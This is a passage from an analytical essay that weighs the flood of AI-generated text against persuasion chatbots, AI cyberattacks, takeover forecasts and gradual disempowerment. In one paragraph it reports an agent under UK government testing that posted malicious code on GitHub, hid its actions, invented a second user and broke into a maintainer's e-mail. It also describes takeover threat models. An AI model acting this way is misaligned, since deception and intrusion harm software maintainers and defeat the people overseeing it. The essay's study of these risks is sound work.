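At the end of 2026, the prediction about friends and the 5% threshold for Twitter both still look likely to hold. The 1% threshold is much tighter, since someone who follows 200 people could follow only two bots. All three predictions depend on what readers notice or suspect, so they could come true either because bots are rare or because they are convincing enough to escape suspicion.

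The prediction about writing looks likely to fail. Alexander already thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would match his posts by 2030, and models have improved greatly since. He set a high bar, requiring the AI to handle every kind of post he writes, including fiction and data analysis, and to make no more factual errors than he does. Graham's complaint suggests that much machine prose is still easy to recognise, but it concerns e-mails that people took little trouble over, so it is weak evidence of what a model can do with careful instructions.

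Substack's top politics blogs will probably still have human authors in 2030, because readers subscribe to them largely for the person. Deciding what counts as human authorship will be harder. Alexander left out blogs whose authorship is uncertain, but did not say how to treat a columnist who has a model rewrite every draft.

### When someone has to read everything

All these arguments concern readers who can ignore a text. An editor with a pile of submissions can't, and neither can a clerk who must answer every letter. For them, scarce attention is a reason to worry about the flood, because each additional text delays the others or gets a more hurried reading.

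Software projects have the same trouble with bug reports. In May 2026, Willison quoted the programmer Armin Ronacher on the slop people were filing against Pi, an open-source coding tool. Ronacher wanted reports that would fit in four lines: the command, the expected result, the actual result and the exact error. A model can surround those four facts with paragraphs of plausible diagnosis, and somebody then has to find them.

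The best reply is that such readers can protect themselves by charging a fee, accepting work only from people they know, or having a model do the first reading. These are versions of the filters Alexander described, but his filters favour people who already have a reputation. He admitted that he would probably block more strangers as chatbots improved, and that he would have missed at least one good conversation that way. That is a small loss for a blogger, but a journal or court that did the same would turn away people it exists to serve.

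This also weakens the sceptics' argument about belief. Simon and colleagues credit journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals with keeping misinformation rare in rich democracies. If the flood takes up those people's time, the public could lose some of its protection even if its appetite for falsehood stays the same. Kapoor and Narayanan saw a related problem with their own proposals, which might leave fact-checkers and platforms to deal with harms that AI companies had made possible.

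### Models that answer back

The sceptics wrote mostly about articles and posts. Simon and colleagues mentioned bots that build relationships with people only in a footnote, and set them aside as speculation. Experiments have since shown that a conversation with a model can change people's minds, even in favour of conspiracy theories (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*). These results weaken the general claim that persuasion is too hard to worry about.

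Reaching people remains a problem even when AI writes the text. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues bought ads on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ads, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

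Chen and colleagues estimate that, across three ways of recruiting people, a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for an ordinary video advertisement. The comparison favors the chatbot because it assumes that conversations work as well in real life as in a survey, but that videos keep only 1% of their effect, the lowest figure that any of 12 experts proposed. The experts' median estimate was 14%, which would lower the video's cost to about $7.

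Chen and colleagues studied people who had to choose to talk to a chatbot, and did not test bots that join conversations uninvited. They expected the danger to grow as more people used chatbots of their own accord, which an estimated 121 million people a day were already doing in March 2025. The company behind a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy anyone's attention. If it used the chatbot to spread propaganda, the harm could be great, but it would come from one trusted source and would not require a flood of text.

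Warnings may offer some protection, though they would not help against a bot that passes for a person. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI, so a label alone might do little. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that telling people an AI might have motives to persuade or manipulate them cut its political influence by about half.

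## The case that other AI dangers come first

Someone can accept every warning about AI-generated text flooding the internet and still think that governments and researchers should spend most of their effort on other AI dangers. People who hold this view mostly worry about AI systems that escape human control, or that help a small group carry out a devastating attack. They compare dangers by how likely each one is, how much damage it would do, whether anyone could repair that damage, and how much difference early work would make.

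The best-known text on this side is still the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or mechanism, so people with very different forecasts could sign it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble saying that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might open up the discussion.

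The Centre for AI Safety's statement compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison matters because governments prepare for both even in years when neither happens. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, pointed out that few people had thought about pandemics before Covid-19, and argued that AI also needed institutions and guardrails before a disaster. But the statement does not rank extinction above present harms, and Hendrycks asked governments to confront both, so putting extinction ahead of the spread of AI-generated text requires a further argument.

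Part of that argument is that people can learn from their mistakes in handling AI-generated text, but not from human extinction. Engineers improved spam filters by trial and error over decades, and each failure cost a little money. A journal that machine-written papers overwhelm one year can change its rules the next. The flood may do some lasting damage, for instance to people's trust in what they read, but people would still be able to try again. Precautions against extinction have to work the first time, so people have to finish them before the danger arrives. That deadline can come sooner than the one for dealing with the flood, even if the danger itself comes later.

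### Date against expected loss

Ranking dangers by date can give the opposite order from ranking them by expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The invented figures in this table show an example.

| Danger | Earliest start | Chance within ten years | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flood | Already here | 100% | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
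| A cyberattack that halts power and payments across a continent | Next year | 25% | $8 trillion | $2 trillion |
| An AI takeover that kills everyone | In five years | 1% | 8 billion lives | 80 million lives, or $8 trillion |

The figure for the flood is $100 billion a year, five times Rao and Reiley's estimate of what spam cost America. The last row uses a value of $100,000 per life, far less than governments of rich countries use when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The flood comes first by date and the takeover last, but ranking the dangers by expected loss exactly reverses that order.

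This calculation counts only people alive today. Some supporters of the priority argument also count the future generations that extinction would prevent, which makes the last row so much larger that even a tiny probability outweighs everything else. Critics reasonably distrust that step, but the example doesn't depend on it. With 8 billion lives at stake, a takeover has a greater expected loss than the flood if its probability is above one in 800. At a probability of one in a million, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives, or $800 million, and the flood would be by far the larger problem.

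Comparing expected losses isn't enough to decide where to spend the next dollar, because some problems are easier to reduce than others. If $10 billion would cut the damage from the flood of AI-generated text by a tenth, it would save $100 billion. To do as much good, the same money would have to lower the probability of a takeover from 1% to 0.9875%. The required reduction is small, which helps explain why the argument persuades so many people. But nobody could measure it, so a donor would have to trust that a research programme had achieved it.

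### Takeover within years

People used to call this the long-term view of AI risk, but the label no longer fits its leading advocates. Hinton already thought in 2023 that the threat was relatively imminent, and some of these advocates now expect it within a few years.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a series of lectures in Toronto on the dangers of AI. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and later headed the US government's AI Safety Institute. Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". At the same event, Hinton said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, was closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knew how to control it.

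Christiano used the word "takeover" to mean that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do now. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as saying that anyone trying to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards.

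Christiano explained how this could happen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the following week. AI companies use their models to speed up research on better models, and at some point they lose control of what they have built. They could slow down, but their security is too weak to stop others from stealing the models or the techniques behind them, and a thief might not slow down. Christiano therefore wants the companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their secrets. He said no single current method offered better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence.

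Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He puts the risk of a takeover in the same period closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view of going ahead at full speed as a 50% chance of disaster, with no time limit.

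If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply at least a 30% chance that superintelligence arriving within the year would lead to one. People can therefore disagree with Christiano about how soon superintelligence will arrive or how hard it will be to control. Someone who saw a 5% chance of superintelligence within the year, and a 10% chance that it would then take over, would put the risk at 0.5%. That is a twentieth of Christiano's figure, but still four times the one in 800 at which takeover outranks the flood of AI text in the example above.

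In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) criticises the reasoning behind forecasts of AI catastrophe, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating pace, becomes superintelligent and then turns out to have lethally wrong goals. These forecasts require every step to happen, so doubt about any step lowers their probability. El Louadi is responding to two 2025 publications, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he describes as treating the destruction or obsolescence of humanity within a decade as almost certain. Doubts strong enough to rule out near-certainty may barely lower a forecast of 10%, and the case for putting other AI dangers first needs much less than near-certainty.

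Other forecasts have given longer timelines. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, though many of them might name an earlier year now that they have seen the models released since. But Christiano's figures are also a judgement, made by someone who knows the technology and the companies well, rather than an estimate based on a record of past cases.

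Field describes one recent case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude when the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. To get past the software's maintainers, the agent hid what it had done, invented a second user to argue that its request was reasonable, and broke into a maintainer's e-mail account. This is good evidence that a model will sometimes deceive people to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that one would try to seize power. The deception also relied on machine-written text, but it needed only a few targeted messages, so limits on bulk posting would not have stopped it.

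Christiano's forecast undermines Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's 2023 assumption that work on runaway AI could wait. If there is even a 1% chance of an AI takeover within a year, that work can't be put off. The flood of AI-generated text still came first, but both problems now need attention at the same time.

### Cyberattacks

A takeover remains a forecast. Cyberattacks have more evidence behind them, so they may be a stronger candidate than the flood of AI text for the nearest tangible risk. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, the institute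 had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing to break in. The test was easier for the models in some respects because the institute had switched off their safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. It is therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of what a criminal could get the public version to do.

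Evidence from real attacks has followed quickly. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). One of the tools involved, Artex, was reportedly behind an October attack that compromised the European Commission.

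None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the NCSC believed that standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also easy to detect, although later ones may not be. So far, AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the institute's results alarmed the NCSC, whose *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

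The case for putting the flood first rested on four premises: the means exist, ordinary profit supplies the motive, no further advance in AI is needed, and the harm has begun. By late 2026, all four are also true of AI-assisted cyberattacks, so they no longer set the flood apart. The NCSC mentions cheap, capable open models and people illegally reselling access to other models, and criminals have made money from break-ins for decades. The flood did start earlier, when ChatGPT's answers reached Stack Overflow in December 2022, but a lead of under four years is a weak reason to give it priority. Cyberattacks are also at least as tangible. A hospital that can't open its patient records has clearly lost a service, although it can usually restore the records from backups, whereas nobody could recover that way from a takeover.

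Cyberattacks also show how hard it is to separate present dangers from later ones. *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) places AI dangers on a single spectrum by how capable a model each requires. Large-scale phishing needed models little better than those of early 2025. Mass surveillance would need slightly better ones, and mass unemployment much better ones. Bioweapons that one person could make with a model's help are further along the spectrum, and AI systems that eliminate humanity are at the end. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who was then moving from Google to Anthropic, called this last danger "Doom" and regarded it as the same worry about still smarter models.

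Carlini spent little time on models that could find unknown flaws in Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, because they would so obviously cause havoc. About twenty months later, the NCSC's chief reported that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The work is defensive, but attackers can use the same ability. If models can move along Carlini's spectrum this quickly, waiting until a danger is tangible may leave little time to prepare.

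Carlini once took the opposite side. In 2019 he represented Google at a dinner OpenAI held to discuss GPT-2, and he intended to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but Carlini later decided that he had been right "for the wrong reasons". The model was harmless because it was incompetent, and the people who worried about its successors had understood the situation better. Anyone who dismisses takeover because today's models have not attempted it could be making the same mistake. But growing abilities don't prove that a model will have dangerous goals, so the spectrum supports the priority argument's estimate of capability more than its estimate of takeover.

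### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Critics of the priority argument often say that its popularity does damage. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, made this objection in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They argued that AI companies use imaginary catastrophes to distract regulators from such harms, and back this up with research that nobody outside the companies can check.

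Bender and Hanna also include the flood of AI-generated text among their concerns. They describe a "synthetic text spill" that makes trustworthy sources harder to find, and harder to trust once found. They would therefore agree with Hoel and Marcus that it is a serious present harm, but they do not put it ahead of the others. Someone wrongly arrested because of faulty face recognition could reasonably object to ranking junk articles first.

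Part of their objection rests on an outdated view that language models had no understanding and could not reason, which led them to treat machines going rogue as a fantasy. Whatever one means by understanding, the models in the British test formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools to break into a network. The political part of the objection could still be right, since companies can exploit a real danger. But Christiano's case fits that suspicion poorly. He recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke as a private citizen, and asking for a pause in algorithmic progress would be an odd way to increase an AI company's sales.

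*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested whether talk of extinction distracts people. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Whichever headlines they had seen, participants were considerably more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

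This is strong evidence against the idea that people who worry more about one risk must worry less about another. It is less relevant to Bender and Hanna's main concern, the attention of regulators, because a ministry with ten AI specialists has to decide what they will work on. Reading a few headlines also differs from following years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Emma Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

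*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and argues that people should generally presume such claims of distraction are false. Some policies do serve both causes. A rule requiring AI agents to identify themselves, if enforceable, would hinder both spammers and an agent that invents supporters for itself. But other policies compete for money and staff, since a grant for detecting machine-written reviews, for example, does nothing to secure a company's most powerful model.

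Warning about extinction may not be a good way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that years of such warnings have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when the subject is close to home, such as jobs, relationships and mental health. Carlini similarly urged those who fear Doom to talk to the public about dangers people are willing to hear about. Talking about present harms might therefore be a good tactic even for someone who puts extinction first.

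### How experts rank the dangers

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But when rating how much concern particular scenarios deserved, 86% answered "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. These results are compatible, because a researcher can think that false information is almost certain to do some harm and that extinction is unlikely but much worse.

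The World Economic Forum asks a broader group how severe about 33 global risks will be over the next two and ten years. For 2024 it surveyed 1,490 experts from academia, business, government and civil society, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development. The World Economic Forum (2024) ranked misinformation and AI as separate risks, as does its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 1,300 people.

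| Risk | 2024 report: two years | 2024 report: ten years | 2026 report: two years | 2026 report: ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 1st | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 29th | 6th | 30th | 5th |

Both reports rank misinformation among the worst risks in the short term and over ten years, while AI ranks near the bottom in the short term but almost as high as misinformation over ten years. No other risk in the 2026 survey rises as many places between the two rankings. This appears to support the old division between a near danger from false content and a distant one from AI itself.

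The categories make that reading doubtful. The forum suggests that respondents may rank AI low as a risk over two years because they count its effects under other headings, including misinformation and war. Misinformation also covers different material from the flood of AI-generated text. It includes deepfake videos, cloned voices and lies that people write themselves, but not masses of accurate but useless bug reports. A ranking also doesn't show how much risks differ in severity, so second and thirtieth could be far apart or quite close.

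AI ranked thirtieth for severity over two years, but eighth when the forum asked respondents to pick the single top risk for 2026. Even then, only 4% chose it, or about 50 people, while misinformation came fifth with 7%. The forum did not ask in either question how much good a given effort would do, and the argument about priority depends on that.

Such surveys are useful evidence of what informed people worry about, and they show that concern about polluted information extends well beyond the writers and editors who have to deal with slop. But we can't use them to judge whether Christiano's 10% is too high. Respondents to the 2026 survey, published in January, also answered months before the British cyber test and the Toronto lectures. They already ranked cyber insecurity sixth among risks over the next two years, 24 places above AI.

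## The view that the flood makes larger dangers worse

Some researchers think the flood could raise the odds of disasters that have nothing to do with text, because a society that can't agree on what is happening will handle every other danger worse. They reject the idea that the flood, cyberattacks and an AI takeover are separate dangers competing for the same money, which is how ranking them against each other treats them.

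In *Flooding The Zone With Shit* (May 2023), David Rosenthal responded to an essay in The Economist that had called AI's threat to public debate deeply troubling but perhaps not existential. Rosenthal thought the threat was existential, because a society needs informed public debate to survive climate change, pandemics and warlike authoritarian governments, even if debate alone won't save it. The title comes from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, who used the phrase in 2018 to describe how to deal with the media. Like Russia's "firehose" of propaganda, the tactic aims to disorient people rather than persuade them.

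Rosenthal's main example was Covid-19, which was still killing about 250 Americans a day. Few Americans treated it as a leading cause of death, partly because they hadn't heard the figures or didn't trust them. Rosenthal blamed a mass of false claims about bleach, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. People had spread such claims since 2020, well before ChatGPT, so the example illustrates the harm bad information can do but isn't evidence of harm from language models.

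The argument for expecting AI to make things worse is that cheaper distribution helps junk much more than careful work. Junk costs little to write, while most of the cost of careful work lies in research and editing. According to Rosenthal, that is why printing had its greatest effect through propaganda pamphlets rather than books, and why the web gave rise to predatory journals, which charge authors a fee and publish almost anything. The analogy is imperfect because a language model, unlike a printing press, can also help with research and editing.

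### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) makes the idea more precise by distinguishing decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, that causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until an event that a healthier society might have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

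Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and misinformation have made rational public debate almost impossible, and cybercrime, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have done further damage. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too distrustful to restore order, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The false content makes recovery much harder, though it doesn't cause the blackout.

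This is a thought experiment, so it can show that such a route is conceivable but not how likely it is. Polluted information is only one of several harms it describes, so the thought experiment is a weak reason to rank the flood above, say, surveillance.

Kasirzadeh concludes that researchers should stop treating social risks and existential risks as separate subjects, but she still recommends different measures against a sudden takeover and against accumulating harms. For the first, she wants central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For the second, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. A government would have to pay for both, so it would still have to choose between near and far risks when drawing up a budget.

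In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had already used the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor", which means something that may not threaten humanity's future directly but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or reduces our ability to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could push them to use nuclear or biological weapons. Rosenthal calls the flood an existential threat but describes a risk factor. The cyber expert Herbert Lin went further, calling information warfare "an existential threat in its own right" (quoted in GZERO Media's *The Fake News Atom Bomb*).

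The milder version has become fairly mainstream. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set the Doomsday Clock, its symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe, nearer to midnight than ever before. Its statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), mentioned among many other reasons that AI could undermine the fact-based discussion needed to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

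### Epistemic security

Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, call a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. They warn that an abundance of information spreads people's attention thin, so an essential message may not reach everyone who needs it. A flood of text could therefore do damage even if none of it were false or harmful on its own.

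Elizabeth Seger's December 2022 article *Exploring epistemic security* explains how a flood of false text could lead people to believe fringe claims. People who are short of time tend to believe what many others seem to believe, and somebody with a text generator can fill a discussion with messages that make a fringe claim look popular. Seger concedes that in one respect the world is more epistemically secure than ever, because good information has never been easier to produce and share, but it is difficult to tell apart from the rest.

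*The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (The Star, 2022), by one of the 2020 report's authors, concludes that even if it were clear how to save the world, a degraded information ecosystem could prevent people from doing it.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that would remain even if all AI-generated text were accurate and well written. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well mainly because they could not run without people. If AI systems take over the work, that protection weakens, and humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system tries to seize power.

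"Culture" in this argument includes beliefs, values, art and media. Ideas compete to spread, and until now they have all needed people to repeat them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea can spread because AI systems favor it, regardless of its effect on people. New ideas may also arrive faster than people can learn to be wary of them. Societies took decades to grow suspicious of spam and online propaganda, and AI could leave them less time to adjust to the next kind of manipulation.

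Kulveit and colleagues offer one early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and journalists wrote about them. These texts became training data for later models, and even a model from another company would adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm was small. Sydney also spread largely because it fascinated people, so it is only a partial example of culture that no longer needs them.

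In a mild version of this future, people would still make plenty of art and argue about politics, but would get most of their news, analysis and entertainment through AI systems and have little power to steer public debate. In an extreme version, they would no longer understand the culture around them. Regulation might not help much, because a government that policed machine-written text to protect public debate would gain power over what its citizens read, which could make the government harder to control.

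Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the change by measuring how much widely consumed content comes from people and how much from AI.

### The causal chain

The argument that the flood weakens a society's defences runs through five stages:

1. Machines write more of the text in circulation.
2. Checking what is true or genuine takes more time and money.
3. People share less reliable knowledge.
4. Governments and the public make slower or worse decisions.
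5. Society is less able to handle a severe threat.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen similarly argue that threats to the information ecosystem affect collective decisions and, through them, pandemics and climate change. They do not measure how strong these connections are.

The growth of machine-written text is the easiest part of this view to test, because researchers can run detectors on samples of pages from different years. To test whether it makes checking take longer, they could compare the hours editors, moderators and officials spent on incoming text before and after ChatGPT. The closure of Clarkesworld to new stories and the fake application to Kyle Kingsbury's server are evidence that it sometimes does. In an older case that Rosenthal mentions, campaigners spent more than a decade accusing Australia's Bureau of Meteorology of faking or botching its temperature records. Several reviews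 rejected the accusations, but according to a former executive, scientists had to put aside research to answer the same questions repeatedly. A language model would let the same number of campaigners ask many more questions. It could also draft the bureau's replies, so the important measure is the net change in staff time.

It is harder to establish whether shared knowledge weakens when checking takes more effort. The best evidence would come from surveys that ask the same people about settled facts over several years and record how much machine-written text they see. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, points to the riots that followed an act of violence in Southport, England, in 2024. Officials were slow to release information, and false stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime. The case suggests that slow checking leaves room for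 falsehoods, but the delay was in official reporting and was unrelated to the volume of text. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that most people see little misinformation anyway.

False information has clearly changed what large groups do in some cases. In 2019, rumours on WhatsApp led customers of Metro Bank to withdraw their money, although the bank was solvent. In 2017, after two men shouted at each other on a London Underground platform, false reports of gunfire spread on Twitter and Christmas shoppers at Oxford Circus stampeded. Both episodes were brief, whereas climate policy takes decades. For slower decisions, Rosenthal suggests comparing excess deaths during the pandemic in the United States with those in New Zealand, Taiwan and Australia. But all three are surrounded by sea and could close their borders, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of misinformation.

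Researchers can't observe a series of existential catastrophes to see whether well-informed societies do better, so they have to rely on smaller crises and exercises. In September 2025 the think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) asked 30 experts to work through four imaginary crises. In one, hostile states spread exaggerated stories about British banks for some time. Small but real thefts from accounts then seem to confirm the stories, and the resulting panic brings down the financial system. Seger says that similar exercises anticipated communication failures during Covid-19 and events resembling the Southport riots. That is a good reason to use them to find weak points, but they can't measure how much the flood raises the risk of a catastrophe.

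Whether the flood makes a danger worse would also depend on the danger. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect information to matter most where the public's behaviour affects the outcome, as with masks and vaccines in a pandemic. They expect AI to make little difference to the danger from asteroids or supervolcanoes.

### How much gets through a long chain

Critics can fairly object that every step adds uncertainty. Suppose each of the four steps from more text to a weaker response has a 70% chance of being real. If the steps are independent, the chance that all four are real is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

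Kasirzadeh expects harms to reinforce one another, in which case the steps are not independent and the chance that all four are real could be higher, up to 70%. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add an argument from expected loss, which can't be assessed without numbers. Suppose a threat has a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years, and the flood raises this to 1.1% if all four steps are real. If the chance of that is 24%, the average increase is 0.024 percentage points, or about 1.9 million lives. At $100,000 per life, the figure used earlier to compare the flood with a takeover, that comes to about $190 billion. The same comparison put the flood's direct damage at $1 trillion, so the indirect harm would be smaller. If the flood raised the threat to 1.5% instead, the indirect harm would be $960 billion, almost as much as the direct damage. The view that the flood does its worst harm indirectly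 therefore requires that the flood raise the threat substantially, as well as a plausible way for it to do so.

### Societies have coped before

Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argues that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising because the crises it must prepare for demand more. For example, a town that got through a slow epidemic by improvising might not have time to do so in a fast one. The paper doesn't claim that our present situation is especially dire or that threats to knowledge will get much worse. It largely accepts that people have survived rumour, censorship and propaganda for centuries, often with far worse access to facts than anyone with a phone has today.

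This is a good reply to complacency, but it gives the flood a smaller role. If the required level is rising anyway, societies should handle information better even if language models change nothing, and limiting machine-written text may not be the best way to do that. For instance, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) complains that Britain has no clear system for resolving uncertainty about information at tense moments for its democracy. Setting one up would help against human rumours too. AI may also be part of the remedy. Sam Stockwell of CETaS says in Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) that the technology creating these risks can also strengthen democratic resilience.

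Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but not that the damage would be unrecoverable, as her definition requires.

More recently, Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe many ways in which harms feed on each other but leave out how people notice a problem, organise and push back. Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers is a small example of this. The criticism goes a little too far, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit et al. discuss attempts to protect human influence through governments and culture. Kulveit et al. expect economic pressure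 to defeat those attempts, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on lobbying and persuasion. The disagreement is about how strong the resistance would be. Jedlička doesn't find that resistance entirely reassuring, and expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

### A catastrophe that skips the chain

A sudden AI takeover might not depend on public debate. If AI companies lost control of their models in the way Paul Christiano fears, even a well-informed public could find out too late to stop it.

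Public knowledge could matter earlier, when governments decide whether to slow AI companies down. Seger notes that crisis management includes scanning for new risks, which are harder to spot in a confused information environment. Someone could also use a disinformation campaign to distract officials from a developing danger.

In the post, Rosenthal accepts that AI escaping human control is an existential risk worth considering, but says that society will face it only after surviving other dangers "which have much shorter fuses". That order was easier to defend in 2023. Christiano now thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year, and public debate may take much longer than that to decay or recover. Kasirzadeh's argument doesn't depend on the order, because she presents accumulation as a second route to catastrophe and doesn't rule out a sudden one.

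## How much of the web is written by machines

Estimates published in 2026 of the machine-written share of the web range from a tenth to a half. They differ mostly because researchers counted different things. Some sampled from all pages now online and others only from new ones, and some counted text that a model had only edited. But two large studies that used the same archive and the same detector still differ by a factor of three on pages in English, which is harder to explain.

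### From flags to a share

The most common detector in these studies is Open Pangram, which the company Pangram released for researchers. It is a small language model further trained on human writing, human writing edited by a model, and text written by a model. It scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). Binoculars, a free alternative, needs no labelled examples. It measures how unlikely the wording is under one language model, adjusts for how unlikely a second model's predictions are under the first, and flags text that scores unusually low. It therefore tends to flag famous texts that models have memorised. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports that Binoculars caused a site hosting the Bible to be classified as machine-written.

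To get from the share of pages that a detector flags to the share that machines wrote, researchers have to correct for its errors. If *t* is the true share, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, the flagged share is *t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × *f*. Solving for *t* gives the usual correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the university essays in the earlier example, the formula gives (9.5% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 5%, which is the true share.

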